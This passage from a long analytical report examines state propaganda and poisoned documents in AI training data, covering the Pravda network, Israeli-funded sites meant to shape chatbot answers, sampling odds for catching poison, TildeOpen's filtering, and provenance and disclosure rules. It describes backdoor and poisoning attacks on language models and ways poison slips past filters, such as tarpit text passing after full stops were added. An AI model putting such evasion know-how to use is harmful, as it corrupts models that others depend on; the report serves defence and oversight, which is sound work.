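DFRLab expects this material to skew future models and cites the 250-document poisoning experiment as a reason for concern. But that experiment relied on a rare trigger phrase. Pravda's articles contain no such phrase, and those about the war in Ukraine compete with a vast amount of other text on the subject.

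Pravda's pages also have to get through developers' filters to end up in training data. The network gets much of its volume by posting the same article on many sites, but developers can remove duplicates before training, as the Olmo 3 team did. They can also block the network's domains, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) did. Blocking would not remove everything. ISD found that hundreds of other web pages link to Pravda articles, and some of those pages probably repeat the claims.

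To find out whether models had memorised propaganda, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open-weight Meta model, the first sentence of an article and let it continue. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so DFRLab could not test Pravda this way and tried three other sources.

The model reproduced a January 2023 RT article almost word for word. The article made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them, so finding a page in Common Crawl does not establish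 that a model learned from it.

The third source was Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that republish state media under other names. Most of its article pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl does not run, so the archive's copies of those pages were empty. If the firms had wanted to reach AI models, they would probably have avoided that design. The model did reproduce a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that Glassbridge sites had carried, but it may have learned the text from a commercial press release service.

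The RT article is good evidence that a model trained on state propaganda. But RT publishes openly for human readers. A model can also recite an article on request without presenting its claims as true when a user asks about them. DFRLab did not test whether the article had changed the model's answers.

### Israeli-funded websites

The clearest written evidence of a government paying to influence chatbots is a contract for work on behalf of Israel. American law requires firms that do public relations for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts. Clock Tower X (2026), the firm of Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, disclosed a contract with Havas, a French advertising group. The department lists the client as the State of Israel, through Havas. The firm promised to provide websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on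 GPT conversations", according to Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). Parscale confirmed the aim in the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* and defended the work by noting that the firm had disclosed it.

Drop Site values the contract at $46.5 million. The firm has published hundreds of articles on its sites, most of which get a few hundred visitors a month. One article claims that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations. Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) reports that within days of the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, the sites claimed that Iranians had celebrated them. Articles that follow the news this quickly are better suited to retrieval than to training, which takes months to have any effect.

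The clearest results also come from retrieval. When Drop Site asked the AI search service Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, it answered "Yes" and listed one of the firm's sites, Allyvia.org, as its top source. Every page on the site carries a notice that Clock Tower X distributes it for the State of Israel, but a user who reads only the chatbot's answer will not see the notice.

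The evidence about training is weaker. Common Crawl captured pages from the firm's sites 912 times between January and June 2026, according to *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site SecurityLab. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) describes Copilot and Gemini as "successfully trained" on the sites. Common Crawl captures and links in chatbots' answers would not establish that the models were trained on them.

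The same article covers a second project, the Hanover Institute, which looks like an American think tank. An advertising firm called Piro created it for the Israeli government's advertising agency. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* found that the institute published 124 reports between 6 and 14 August 2026. Most have titles that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "What is the Current Situation in the Gaza Strip?"

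The evidence that Piro wrote these reports for AI is strong but indirect. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found a file on the site that makes pages easier for language models to read. Piro also sells a service for shaping chatbots' answers about its clients. But its filings describe the aim as educating the American public and do not mention AI. Its co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico that the work was meant to counter misinformation with sourced facts.

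Not all of the reports are one-sided. One calls foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, which contradicts Israel's prime minister. *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (Hanover Institute, 2026) put 20 questions about an antisemitic conspiracy theory to ChatGPT and found that it rejected the theory every time. SecurityLab reports that ChatGPT found several of the institute's reports through search but warned about the site's funding. It also reports that there is no evidence that the reports are in any model's training data.

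### Other governments

Israel's campaign is easier to document than Russia's because American law requires the firms it hired to disclose their work. Those disclosures do not show that Israel does more of this than other countries. Iran and North Korea both use AI to write and translate propaganda, but Riddle Russia, a website about Russian politics, reports that nobody has uncovered a large effort by either to contaminate models.

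Chatbots may also rely on state-funded media that nobody planted to reach them. The Washington Free Beacon's *'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source* found that Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, was one of the two sources that leading chatbots used most on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The Free Beacon is a conservative American outlet that is very critical of Al Jazeera. Al Jazeera has a large human audience and many reporters in the region, so its prominence in search results is not evidence of a campaign aimed at AI.

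### What would prove an attack on training data?

An investigator would first have to trace the text to a government and show that the government wanted to influence AI models. The investigator would then have to show that the text was in a particular model's training data, either from the developer's records or, sometimes, by getting the model to recite long passages of it. The model would have to repeat the planted claim with web search turned off. Finally, a version of the model trained without the text would have to repeat the claim less often, since the model could have learned it from another source.

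No public case meets this standard. The table compares the main candidates, along with the Chinese state-coordinated media that Waight and colleagues studied.

| Text | Aim of influencing AI | Found in a model's training data | Changed answers without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Suspected | No, only in Common Crawl | Not shown |
| RT's article on laboratories | No evidence | Yes, in Llama 3.1 | Not tested |
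| Clock Tower X's sites | Written in a contract | No, only in Common Crawl | Not shown |
| Hanover Institute's reports | Likely | No | Not shown |
| Chinese state-coordinated media | No evidence | Very likely, in several commercial models | Yes in an experiment, and probably in commercial models |

The best evidence that state text affects training comes from news the Chinese state produced for its own citizens. Israeli-funded sites are the best evidence that a state intends to influence other countries' chatbots, but nobody has shown that these sites affected training. The lack of a proven attack is only mildly reassuring, because the largest AI companies keep their training data secret and outsiders would struggle to detect a successful attack.

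Researchers could still learn a lot by comparing open-weight base models trained before and after November 2024, when Common Crawl began collecting many more Pravda pages. They could measure the probability each model assigns, without web search, to claims that appear almost nowhere outside Pravda, such as the one about 13 laboratories in Armenia. If the probabilities were higher only in the newer models, Pravda would be a plausible cause. Training small models with and without Pravda's pages would then test whether those pages were responsible.

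## Would inspecting a corpus catch slanted or poisoned documents?

Text that a model has already learned is hard to remove, so DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl and filtering out harmful pages before training. Governments that supply or certify a corpus could inspect it the same way. Inspectors would struggle to find a few hundred poisoned documents in a large corpus. Slanted documents are much easier to find, but an inspector who agrees with the slant will let them through.

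### How many documents would inspectors have to read?

Suppose a corpus of *N* documents contains *k* poisoned ones, and inspectors read *n* documents chosen at random. Assume for now that they recognise poison on sight. The chance that they find at least one poisoned document is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*

The part in brackets is the chance that a single document is clean. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* are clean.

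The Chinese internet regulator's corpus has 100 million items. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the country's standard for generative AI services, requires assessors to check at least 4,000 items of each kind by hand. If someone had hidden 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, enough for the gibberish backdoor described earlier, assessors who checked 4,000 items would have about a 1% chance of reading one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 1.2 million documents. At a minute each, that would take one person about ten years of full-time work. A government could pay for this, but 1.2 million documents is 300 times the minimum in the standard.

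The table applies the formula to a sample of 4,000 documents in other cases.

| What the corpus contains | Share of documents | Expected number in the sample | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents among 100 million | 0.00025% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 250 poisoned documents in the ministry's history corpus | 0.042% | 1.7 | 81% |
| 500,000 poisoned documents among 100 million | 0.5% | 20 | Almost 100% |
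| State-coordinated news, at the rate found in CulturaX's Chinese documents | 1.64% | 66 | Almost 100% |

The second row is for a corpus of about 600,000 documents, which is the total if the ministry's documents are about as long as the poisoned ones in the 250-document experiment. Sampling works much better on a corpus of this size. It also works better against more ambitious attacks, such as the backdoor that made agents run an attacker's program. That backdoor took about 500,000 documents, and a sample of 4,000 would almost certainly include some of them.

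Training that makes a model misbehave in general can require a far larger share of bad data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the effect appeared when between 25% and 75% of 6,000 examples were bad. At 25%, an inspector who read 20 examples would have a 99.7% chance of seeing a bad one.

Even if assessors found poison, the corpus could still pass, because the Chinese standard allows 160 failures and the third row has only 20 poisoned documents. The standard is stricter about labelled examples that teach a model particular tasks. If assessors find illegal content in a sample of these examples, the provider must discard the whole batch. A similar rule would make sense for poison, because an attacker who planted one document has probably planted others.

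Assessors must also check at least 10% of the data with software. A tenth of the regulator's corpus would contain about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, and the chance that it contained none is practically zero. The software would therefore scan some poisoned documents, but it would still have to identify them as poisoned.

### Would anyone recognise the poison?

A program could quickly find the poisoned text in the 250-document experiment, because it is gibberish with a very high perplexity. A history that cites a false treaty clause is much harder to catch, because an inspector would have to look up the treaty to notice the error. If inspectors recognise only one poisoned document in ten, they have to read about 12 million documents for a 95% chance of finding one. Even reading every document would not have helped in the experiment with lists of numbers, because the lists that taught a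 model to answer in German contained no German.

Developers' usual filters were not designed to find errors of fact or logic. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on the output of Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers text and code with deliberate mistakes. About two-thirds of the code samples contained invented facts, misused software functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the code passed the filters developed for StarCoder2, a language model for code, compared with 95.0% of real code.

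The team also tested "tarpits", programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of this text passed at first, but 91.9% passed after the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. They found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page had reached the FineWeb training corpus.

Detectors built to find unusual or harmful examples don't necessarily do better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three abnormal-text detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most versions of these checks found none of the poisoned examples, which read like ordinary text on the subject. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) likewise found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

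A detector that recognises poison may still raise too many false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In the regulator's corpus, it would flag 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 4,400 would be poisoned. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem in detecting poisoned search documents. Real false alarm rates can be higher than 1%. *TraceGuard* (2026), a study of a filter for images with captions, reports that the filter removed 5% to 10% of the data in collections that contained no poison, and 20% of the data in a mixture of those collections.

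False alarms matter less to a developer who only wants safe data. The developer could delete everything the detector flagged, losing 1% of the corpus, and only 25 poisoned documents would remain. In the gibberish experiment, even 100 were too few for the attack to work. But a government that wants to know whether someone attacked its archive would have to investigate a million flagged documents. Deleting flagged documents would also be a poor choice for an archive in a rare language, where unusual documents may be the most valuable.

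### Why can slanted text pass inspection?

State media is easy to find when it appears on its own sites. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* used a list of only 1,183 web addresses to find 118 million articles, or 58 million after removing duplicates.

Whether such an article fails an inspection depends on the rules. CSET translated a draft of China's data standard, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and points out in a note that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The final standard for AI services lists 29 kinds of unacceptable training content, and bias in favour of the government isn't one of them. It also directs providers to make their models' answers fit "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This could prevent a dangerous error about a drug dose,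 but the mainstream perception of Xinjiang in China is largely what state media has published.

An assessor who follows these rules could read 66 official articles in a sample of 4,000 and record every one as acceptable. The same assessor might reject a famine survivor's memoir for harming the national image. If the provider then removes the documents that fail, a more thorough inspection makes the corpus more slanted.

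Inspectors elsewhere can also overlook a slant they share. A British reviewer might approve a history of the Empire that omits the same events their schoolbooks left out.

Reading a corpus will not reveal which documents were left out. If a ministry omitted memoirs of a famine, inspectors could read the entire corpus without learning that the memoirs exist. They would have to compare the corpus with an outside source, such as a foreign library's catalogue of books about the famine.

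AI models could do much of the reading. In one method, described in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a model reads each training example and judges whether training on many examples like it would contribute to broad misalignment. A similar question might help detect slant, because slant builds up over many documents that look harmless individually. But the choice of model would matter, because one that calls China's political system "whole-process people's democracy" would probably miss the slant in an article that uses the same phrase.

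### How TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian text

With funding from the European Commission, the Latvian company Tilde trained TildeOpen, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, on text in 34 European languages. It filtered state propaganda from the training data using inspectors' judgments that differed sharply from the Russian government's. The developers write in *TildeOpen LLM* that, to their knowledge, nobody had filtered a model's training data in this way before.

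They first blocked whole websites, regardless of language, including the Pravda network, outlets under EU sanctions and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. They still found hostility to the West and propaganda against Ukraine in the remaining Russian text. They then used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups, based on which words tend to occur together, and deleted every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects.

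This content filtering removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The final corpus still held 77.5 billion tokens of Russian, more than of any other language except English, German, French and Polish.

The developers treated Russian differently because of the scale of Russia's online propaganda and because of Russian law. People who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine can face up to 15 years in prison, and Russia has also greatly restricted what people may say about LGBT subjects. As a result, one view appears in Russian text on these topics far more often than it would if people could write freely. A developer who leaves the text as it is would carry the effects of censorship into the model.

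Nobody has measured whether the filter worked. The developers could not afford to train a second model without it, and they did not test the finished model for political bias. They warn that it may still repeat Russian propaganda. Tilde has published results only for language and knowledge. On a Russian reading comprehension test, TildeOpen scored 84.6%, slightly above the 84.2% of EuroLLM, another European model. The filter evidently did not ruin the model's Russian, though the comparison can't rule out a smaller loss.

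The developers explain that most bias tests exist only in English and reflect American concerns. In 2026, the Institute of the Estonian Language ran a more suitable test, asking 60 models 75 questions in three languages about 14 Russian propaganda claims. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, some questions were neutral and others biased or manipulative. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and the French company Mistral's models finished in the bottom third. A Claude model also graded the answers, which could have raised the Claude models' scores, although disinformation experts checked its grading. Researchers could train two copies of TildeOpen, one with the filter and one without, teach both to answer questions, and then give them this test.

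Lapa LLM is a Ukrainian model built on Google's Gemma. Its developers scored documents for propaganda, which is less drastic than deleting whole topics. They say tests show the filtering works, but their announcement gave no figures. One developer told the Ukrainian news site dev.ua that nobody could manually check the 6 trillion tokens Google had used to train the original model. But the Lapa team published the 35 billion tokens it added so that other researchers could inspect them. This is a sensible defence against slant, because outside readers may object to things the developers consider normal.

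### Why lists of banned sites miss copied text

TildeOpen's lists of banned sites could not have caught all the propaganda, because other sites republish it. In *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll*, Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues (2024) searched for copies of 1,547 articles that RT had published in 2023 and found identical or nearly identical text on about 400 other domains. Although the EU bans RT, searches set to Belgium returned copies on 316 domains. One of these sites covers sport, grilling and cars for men, but takes almost all of its world news from RT. A newer investigation, reported by the Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24, found more than 500 cases of media in ten EU countries republishing Russian state news.

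Some sites credit RT openly, and Schafer and colleagues could not tell whether the others wanted to spread propaganda or just attract visitors. The motive makes no difference for a training corpus. The problem isn't limited to Russia, since only 12% of the Chinese state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues found came from known government or news domains.

A developer could keep adding domains to the list, but some are too useful to block. Reddit was among the 15 domains that appeared most often in the RT study, even though it bans links to RT, because users linked to copies on other sites. Blocking all of Reddit would remove a lot of ordinary conversation. Developers can instead compare documents with known state articles, as Waight and colleagues did, but a method that counts shared word sequences will miss translations. TildeOpen's topic rule could catch copies on any site because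 it didn't depend on the web address. But the developers applied it only to Russian text, so an RT article translated into Polish could have stayed in the corpus.

### Is such a filter political too?

Tilde's rule for Russian is also political curation, because its developers decided which subjects the model should not learn about from Russian text. The rule removed documents on those subjects, whatever view they took. It could have removed a Russian exile's essay against the war as well as a speech in favour of it. It could also have removed a memoir of Stalin's labour camps or a gay teenager's forum post. The famine memoirs in the ministry's archive would be missing for a different reason, but the model would likewise learn nothing from them.

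The developers reply that they excluded sanctioned sites because EU law required it, not as an editorial choice. That defence doesn't apply to the topic rule, which no law required. For that rule, they argue that Russian text is one-sided because people who disagree are punished, not because Russians naturally agree. They accept that their strict filtering may have reduced the model's knowledge of Russian society and culture.

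This is a good reason to correct the imbalance, and anyone can check it by reading Russian law. It also distinguishes Tilde's case from that of a government that calls foreign text biased simply for disagreeing with it. But it doesn't show that deleting the subjects was the best correction. The developers could have kept the Russian documents that criticised the government, or added more from Russian journalists in exile.

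Their claim that text in the other languages comes from places with varied opinions is also too broad. TildeOpen supports Turkish, Hungarian and Serbian, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* rates nearly all the state media pages from Turkey, and all those from Hungary and Serbia, as government-controlled. These countries still have independent media, but they differ from Russia only in degree. To its credit, Tilde published its rule and its reasons, so critics have something specific to dispute.

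### Is an official corpus safer than the open web?

A government that distributes its corpus as complete files avoids the expired-domain attack, and it can add a checksum, a short code that shows whether a file has been changed. If it also accepts documents only from people it knows, it excludes the comment-section posts that Graf and colleagues simulated, unless its own staff copy pages from the web. Central inspection also saves money, because every developer who uses the corpus benefits if a government pays inspectors to read 1.2 million documents.

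These controls don't stop an employee who has permission to add documents. The risk also grows with the number of organisations that contribute. Nearly 100 research institutes helped build Aocang, China's national scientific corpus. If each of 100 contributors had an independent 1% chance of letting in an attacker, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. The 1% is only an illustration, but the same calculation applies to China's plan to combine data from government departments, companies and universities.

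A successful attack on an official corpus could also reach many models at once, because the same 250 documents might poison both a small company's model and a much larger one. DFRLab notes that smaller developers and open-weight developers are more likely to rely on public data and less likely to check it rigorously.

Official approval could make them check even less. Tilde's developers trusted earlier curators for some of the work even without a government certificate. Their English data was too large for their deduplication tool, so they relied on the original compilers to have removed duplicates. They also relied on those compilers to have respected website owners who did not want their text used for AI. A small company would have even more reason to trust a corpus approved by its own government. China's standard partly guards against this by requiring providers to sample each source again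 after collecting it, but that check is for illegal content and may miss poison that reads like ordinary text.

Inspection becomes far more practical if the supplier knows where each document came from. Suppose 100 institutes each contribute a million documents, and investigators learn that someone broke into one institute's computers. If all 250 poisoned documents came from there, the investigators would have a 95% chance of finding at least one by reading about 12,000 of that institute's documents. They would need to read about 1.2 million to have the same chance if they searched the whole corpus.

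## What can records of a dataset's origin prove?

Investigators can save a lot of work by reading only one institute's documents, but they need a reliable record of which institute supplied each document. A record of where data came from and what people did to it is called its provenance. Some tools only store the supplier's claims about provenance, while others let an outsider check some of those claims.

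| Tool | What it establishes | Whom users must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | What the supplier claims about the dataset | The supplier | Staff time |
| Source and licence records | Where each file or document is supposed to come from | Whoever filled in the records | Staff time, which grows with the number of sources |
| Hash | The file is the same as when someone computed the hash | Whoever published the hash | Seconds of computing |
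| Signature | The holder of a particular key approved the file | The key's owner, and whoever vouches for the key | Keeping the key safe |
| Proof of training data | The declared data produced the model, apart from small additions | An auditor who sees the company's secrets | At least 1.3% of the computing used in training |

### Written records

Documentation is a supplier's own description of a dataset. *TEDI* (2025) is a set of indicators for comparing such descriptions, based on whether they mention the data's origin, the collection method, licences, manual review and an audit. A ministry could meet most of these indicators by writing that its staff chose the texts from the national archive and reviewed them by hand, without having to mention that they left out memoirs of a famine.

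More detailed records track individual files. *SetGo* (2026), a tool for scientific datasets, lists each file, the steps that produced it, and the people or systems responsible. It also checks licences against a public register. Software can check whether the "source" field has been filled in, but not whether the entry is true.

In practice, records of a dataset's origin are often incomplete or wrong. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace datasets by hand, documented licensing and attribution problems across widely used corpora. The initiative's 2023 audit covered more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for over 70% of them, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong.

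The initiative later audited nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restrict commercial use. A source's licence terms can be lost when someone repackages its text, and the fact that the source was a state news agency could be lost in the same way.

Good records help developers choose data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, used the initiative's tools to keep only datasets with an audited open licence and original sources in the public domain. A developer could exclude state media in the same way if someone had recorded who controlled each source.

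### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code from a file of any length. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and an attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files to find another with the same code, which is impossible in practice. An ordinary laptop can hash the ministry's billion tokens, about 4 gigabytes, in less than a minute.

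The ministry can also hash each document separately and combine the codes in pairs:

parent = *H*(left ∘ right)

*H* is the hash function, and ∘ joins two codes end to end. The program repeats this until one code, called the root, covers the whole corpus. For the ministry's 600,000 documents, that takes 20 rounds. Someone who has the root can confirm that a particular document is in the corpus using at most 20 other codes, without downloading the other documents.

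An attacker who replaces the corpus on the ministry's website can also replace the hash printed next to it. A digital signature lets users detect the change. The ministry uses a secret key to compute a second code from the hash, and anyone can check that code with a matching public key. Only someone with the secret key could have produced the code. Users also need to know that the public key belongs to the ministry, so an organisation called a certificate authority vouches for it.

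*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends both tools. Under the guidance, suppliers should sign the original data, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision. It also recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not delete from. Developers should check the database's certificate before each training run and stop if the check fails.

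Hashes are of little use for newly crawled web pages, which have no approved earlier version to compare.

### One corpus, altered twice

Suppose the ministry signs its corpus, and a foreign agent then breaks into a university server that offers a copy. The agent replaces 250 documents with ones that cite the false treaty clause. When a developer downloads the copy and computes its root, the result doesn't match the one the ministry signed. The developer can detect the tampering this way and use the separate document codes to find the 250 changed documents, without reading any of them or knowing what poison looks like, then get the originals from the ministry.

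Now suppose the agent works for the company that scans the ministry's books and plants the 250 documents before release. The ministry hashes the altered corpus and signs it. Every later copy matches the hash and has a valid signature, so the poisoned documents pass the checks as authentic. A developer who skips other checks because of the signature makes the attack easier.

Signing earlier in the process would help. If the scanning company's employees had to sign each batch they entered in the ledger, the false documents would carry the agent's signature. The ledger wouldn't show that they were false, but once a historian noticed one false clause, investigators could examine everything else the agent had added.

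The same ledger could show that an official removed the famine memoirs, but only if it started before the selection and outsiders had their own copies of it. Otherwise the ministry could replace it with a new ledger that never listed the memoirs.

### Proving what a model was trained on

A company could publish excellent records for one corpus and train its model on another. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a "proof of training data", a procedure that lets a developer convince an auditor that particular data produced a particular model.

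The auditor could simply repeat the training, but a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Under Choi and colleagues' proposal, the developer instead gives the auditor the data, the training code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The developer must also derive the model's random starting point and the order of the data from this number:

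seed = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *r*)

Here *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the pieces of training data, and *r* is a random number the developer picks. Changing one letter in one document gives a completely different order. A developer who trained on one dataset therefore can't easily find another that fits the same checkpoints.

The auditor next tests whether the model memorised the data when the developer says it did:

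memorisation = average penalty on held-out text − penalty on *d*

The penalty is the one used in pretraining, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Models predict text they have just been trained on slightly better than similar text they have never seen. This advantage is usually greatest at the first checkpoint after that training and then fades. If the developer invented a checkpoint or skipped some of the data, the expected peak is missing or weaker. Testing 1% of the data is enough to detect this.

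Finally, the auditor retrains a few suspicious or randomly chosen segments and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints. The two never match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences, so the auditor has to allow some error.

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The memorisation and data-order tests used 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any retraining. They exposed a record that combined two training runs and another with invented checkpoints. They could also detect when the developer had skipped as little as 5% of a segment's data.

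Undeclared data is harder to find because the auditor doesn't have the text to test for. Retraining a segment did reveal additions, including GitHub code equal to 5% of the segment's data. But the 250 poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment contained only 420,000 tokens, or 0.09% of the about 490 million in each segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

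The method could therefore catch a company that secretly trained on a large state corpus, but probably not one that hid a few hundred poisoned documents. If the poisoned documents were already in the corpus the company declared, it would pass without lying. A government that required companies to train on official texts could also use the test for skipped data to check that they had obeyed.

Proofs of training data also don't cover much of post-training. They exclude reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards good answers, because the model generates the data during training. Chinese models' refusals seem to come mainly from post-training, so even a perfect proof of the pretraining corpus might not explain them.

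### Proofs that keep the data secret

Few companies would willingly show an auditor all their data and model parameters, especially an auditor from a rival country. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to do so, because they let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs.

Cryptographic proofs are still far too slow for training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that early practical versions worked only on very simple models, and that a later system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps in the GPT-2 experiment would take more than six months, and each training step of a large language model involves far more calculation. Liang, Guo and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques.

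*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes proofs for fine-tuning, the shorter stage in which a developer adapts an existing model. Provenance records would establish which datasets the developer was allowed to use, and the proofs would show which batches of data changed the model. This might suit a company that adapts an open-weight model to a national corpus, but it would not cover the original model's pretraining.

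Liang and colleagues' own system makes proofs much faster by leaving training out of them. The auditor first decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts a text. The company then commits to its model by publishing a code that it can't later match to different parameters. The auditor chooses the test passages only after that, so the company can't prepare the model for them. Finally, the company proves what score the model got.

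Proving a model's main operations on passages of 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These times come from separate tests of the operations, not from one complete proof of a model.

The result proves only how a model behaves on chosen text, but it could still provide a clue about what the model learned from. An auditor could choose passages that appear only in the ministry's corpus and compare the model's penalty on them with its penalty on similar unpublished text. A much lower penalty on the ministry's passages would suggest that the model had memorised them. An ordinary penalty wouldn't show that the company had avoided the corpus, since models don't memorise most of what they are trained on.

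### Would disclosure laws reveal a state corpus?

China requires companies to record the sources of their training data, but not to publish those records. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of a general-purpose model's training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

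Under the template, developers must name a free public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data they used of the same kind, such as text. If a developer used 5.9 trillion tokens of public text, the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, the threshold would be 177 billion tokens. The developer would not have to name the Chinese internet regulator's corpus, which has 50 billion tokens, or the ministry's.

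A ministry could avoid attention more easily by supplying its corpus privately. Developers have to name a private dataset only if its use is publicly known. Otherwise, they have to give only a general description, such as "historical texts in the national language". If the ministry sold them a licence, developers would have to disclose only that they had licensed data and whether it was text, images or something else.

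Developers must list the top 10% of domains, by amount of content, from the pages they crawl themselves, though the requirement is lower for small companies. A large state newspaper would probably be on the list. But if the pages came from Common Crawl, the developer can name that archive as a public dataset instead of listing the sites. If developers use only part of a named public dataset, they have to describe in general terms how they chose that part. They don't have to disclose what their chatbots look up while answering.

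Companies were slow to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. OpenAI published another summary in September for GPT-6 Astra.

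California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, looks stricter as written. It requires developers to publish a summary covering 12 topics, the first of which is "the sources or owners of the datasets", according to the text published by FindLaw. It sets no minimum size for a dataset. Developers must also say whether they cleaned or modified the data and why, which could expose a filter like the one DeepSeek used to remove "values influenced by regional cultures". With a few exceptions, the law applies to any system available to the public in California, so it appears to cover Chinese chatbots too.

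In practice, the answers have been vague. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Readers couldn't tell from this whether a government ministry was one of the partners. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), Anthropic's first disclosure was similarly general. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers it unclear whether such descriptions are enough to comply with the statute.

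The table takes the wording of California's law literally, although developers have not read it that way.

| Government text used in training | EU template | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| A free public corpus | Named if it exceeds the 3% threshold | Source or owner named |
| A corpus supplied privately | Named only if publicly known | Source or owner named |
| State news that the developer crawled | Named if the site is among the largest | Probably named, but the detail required is unclear |
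| State news copied to another site | At most, the other site is named | At most, the other site is named |
| Documents the government left out | No disclosure | No disclosure |

The courts may narrow California's law further. Elon Musk's company xAI argues that it forces developers to speak against their will and give away trade secrets, because even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what to collect. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

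The security guidance from the NSA and its partners is voluntary and concerns companies' internal records, so a company could follow it without disclosing anything to the public. Some of its advice could favour text from state sources. It recommends using authoritative sources where possible, and a national archive would easily qualify. For crawled data, it suggests trusting material that appears on many websites. That makes an attack harder for a lone outsider, but state-scripted news and the Pravda network's articles already appear on many sites.

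Its advice to add clean data until clean examples outnumber poisoned ones also looks unreliable, given the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues.

### What good is a known source?

A valid signature on the history corpus proves that the ministry issued its two lines about the famine, but not that two lines are enough. The NSA guidance likewise says that signed records attached to media files help establish authenticity but can't show whether the content is true.

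Supporters of disclosure reply that people can judge a source once they know what it is. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation, argues in its brief for the California case, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that transparency lets people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. AI researchers told the same court that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

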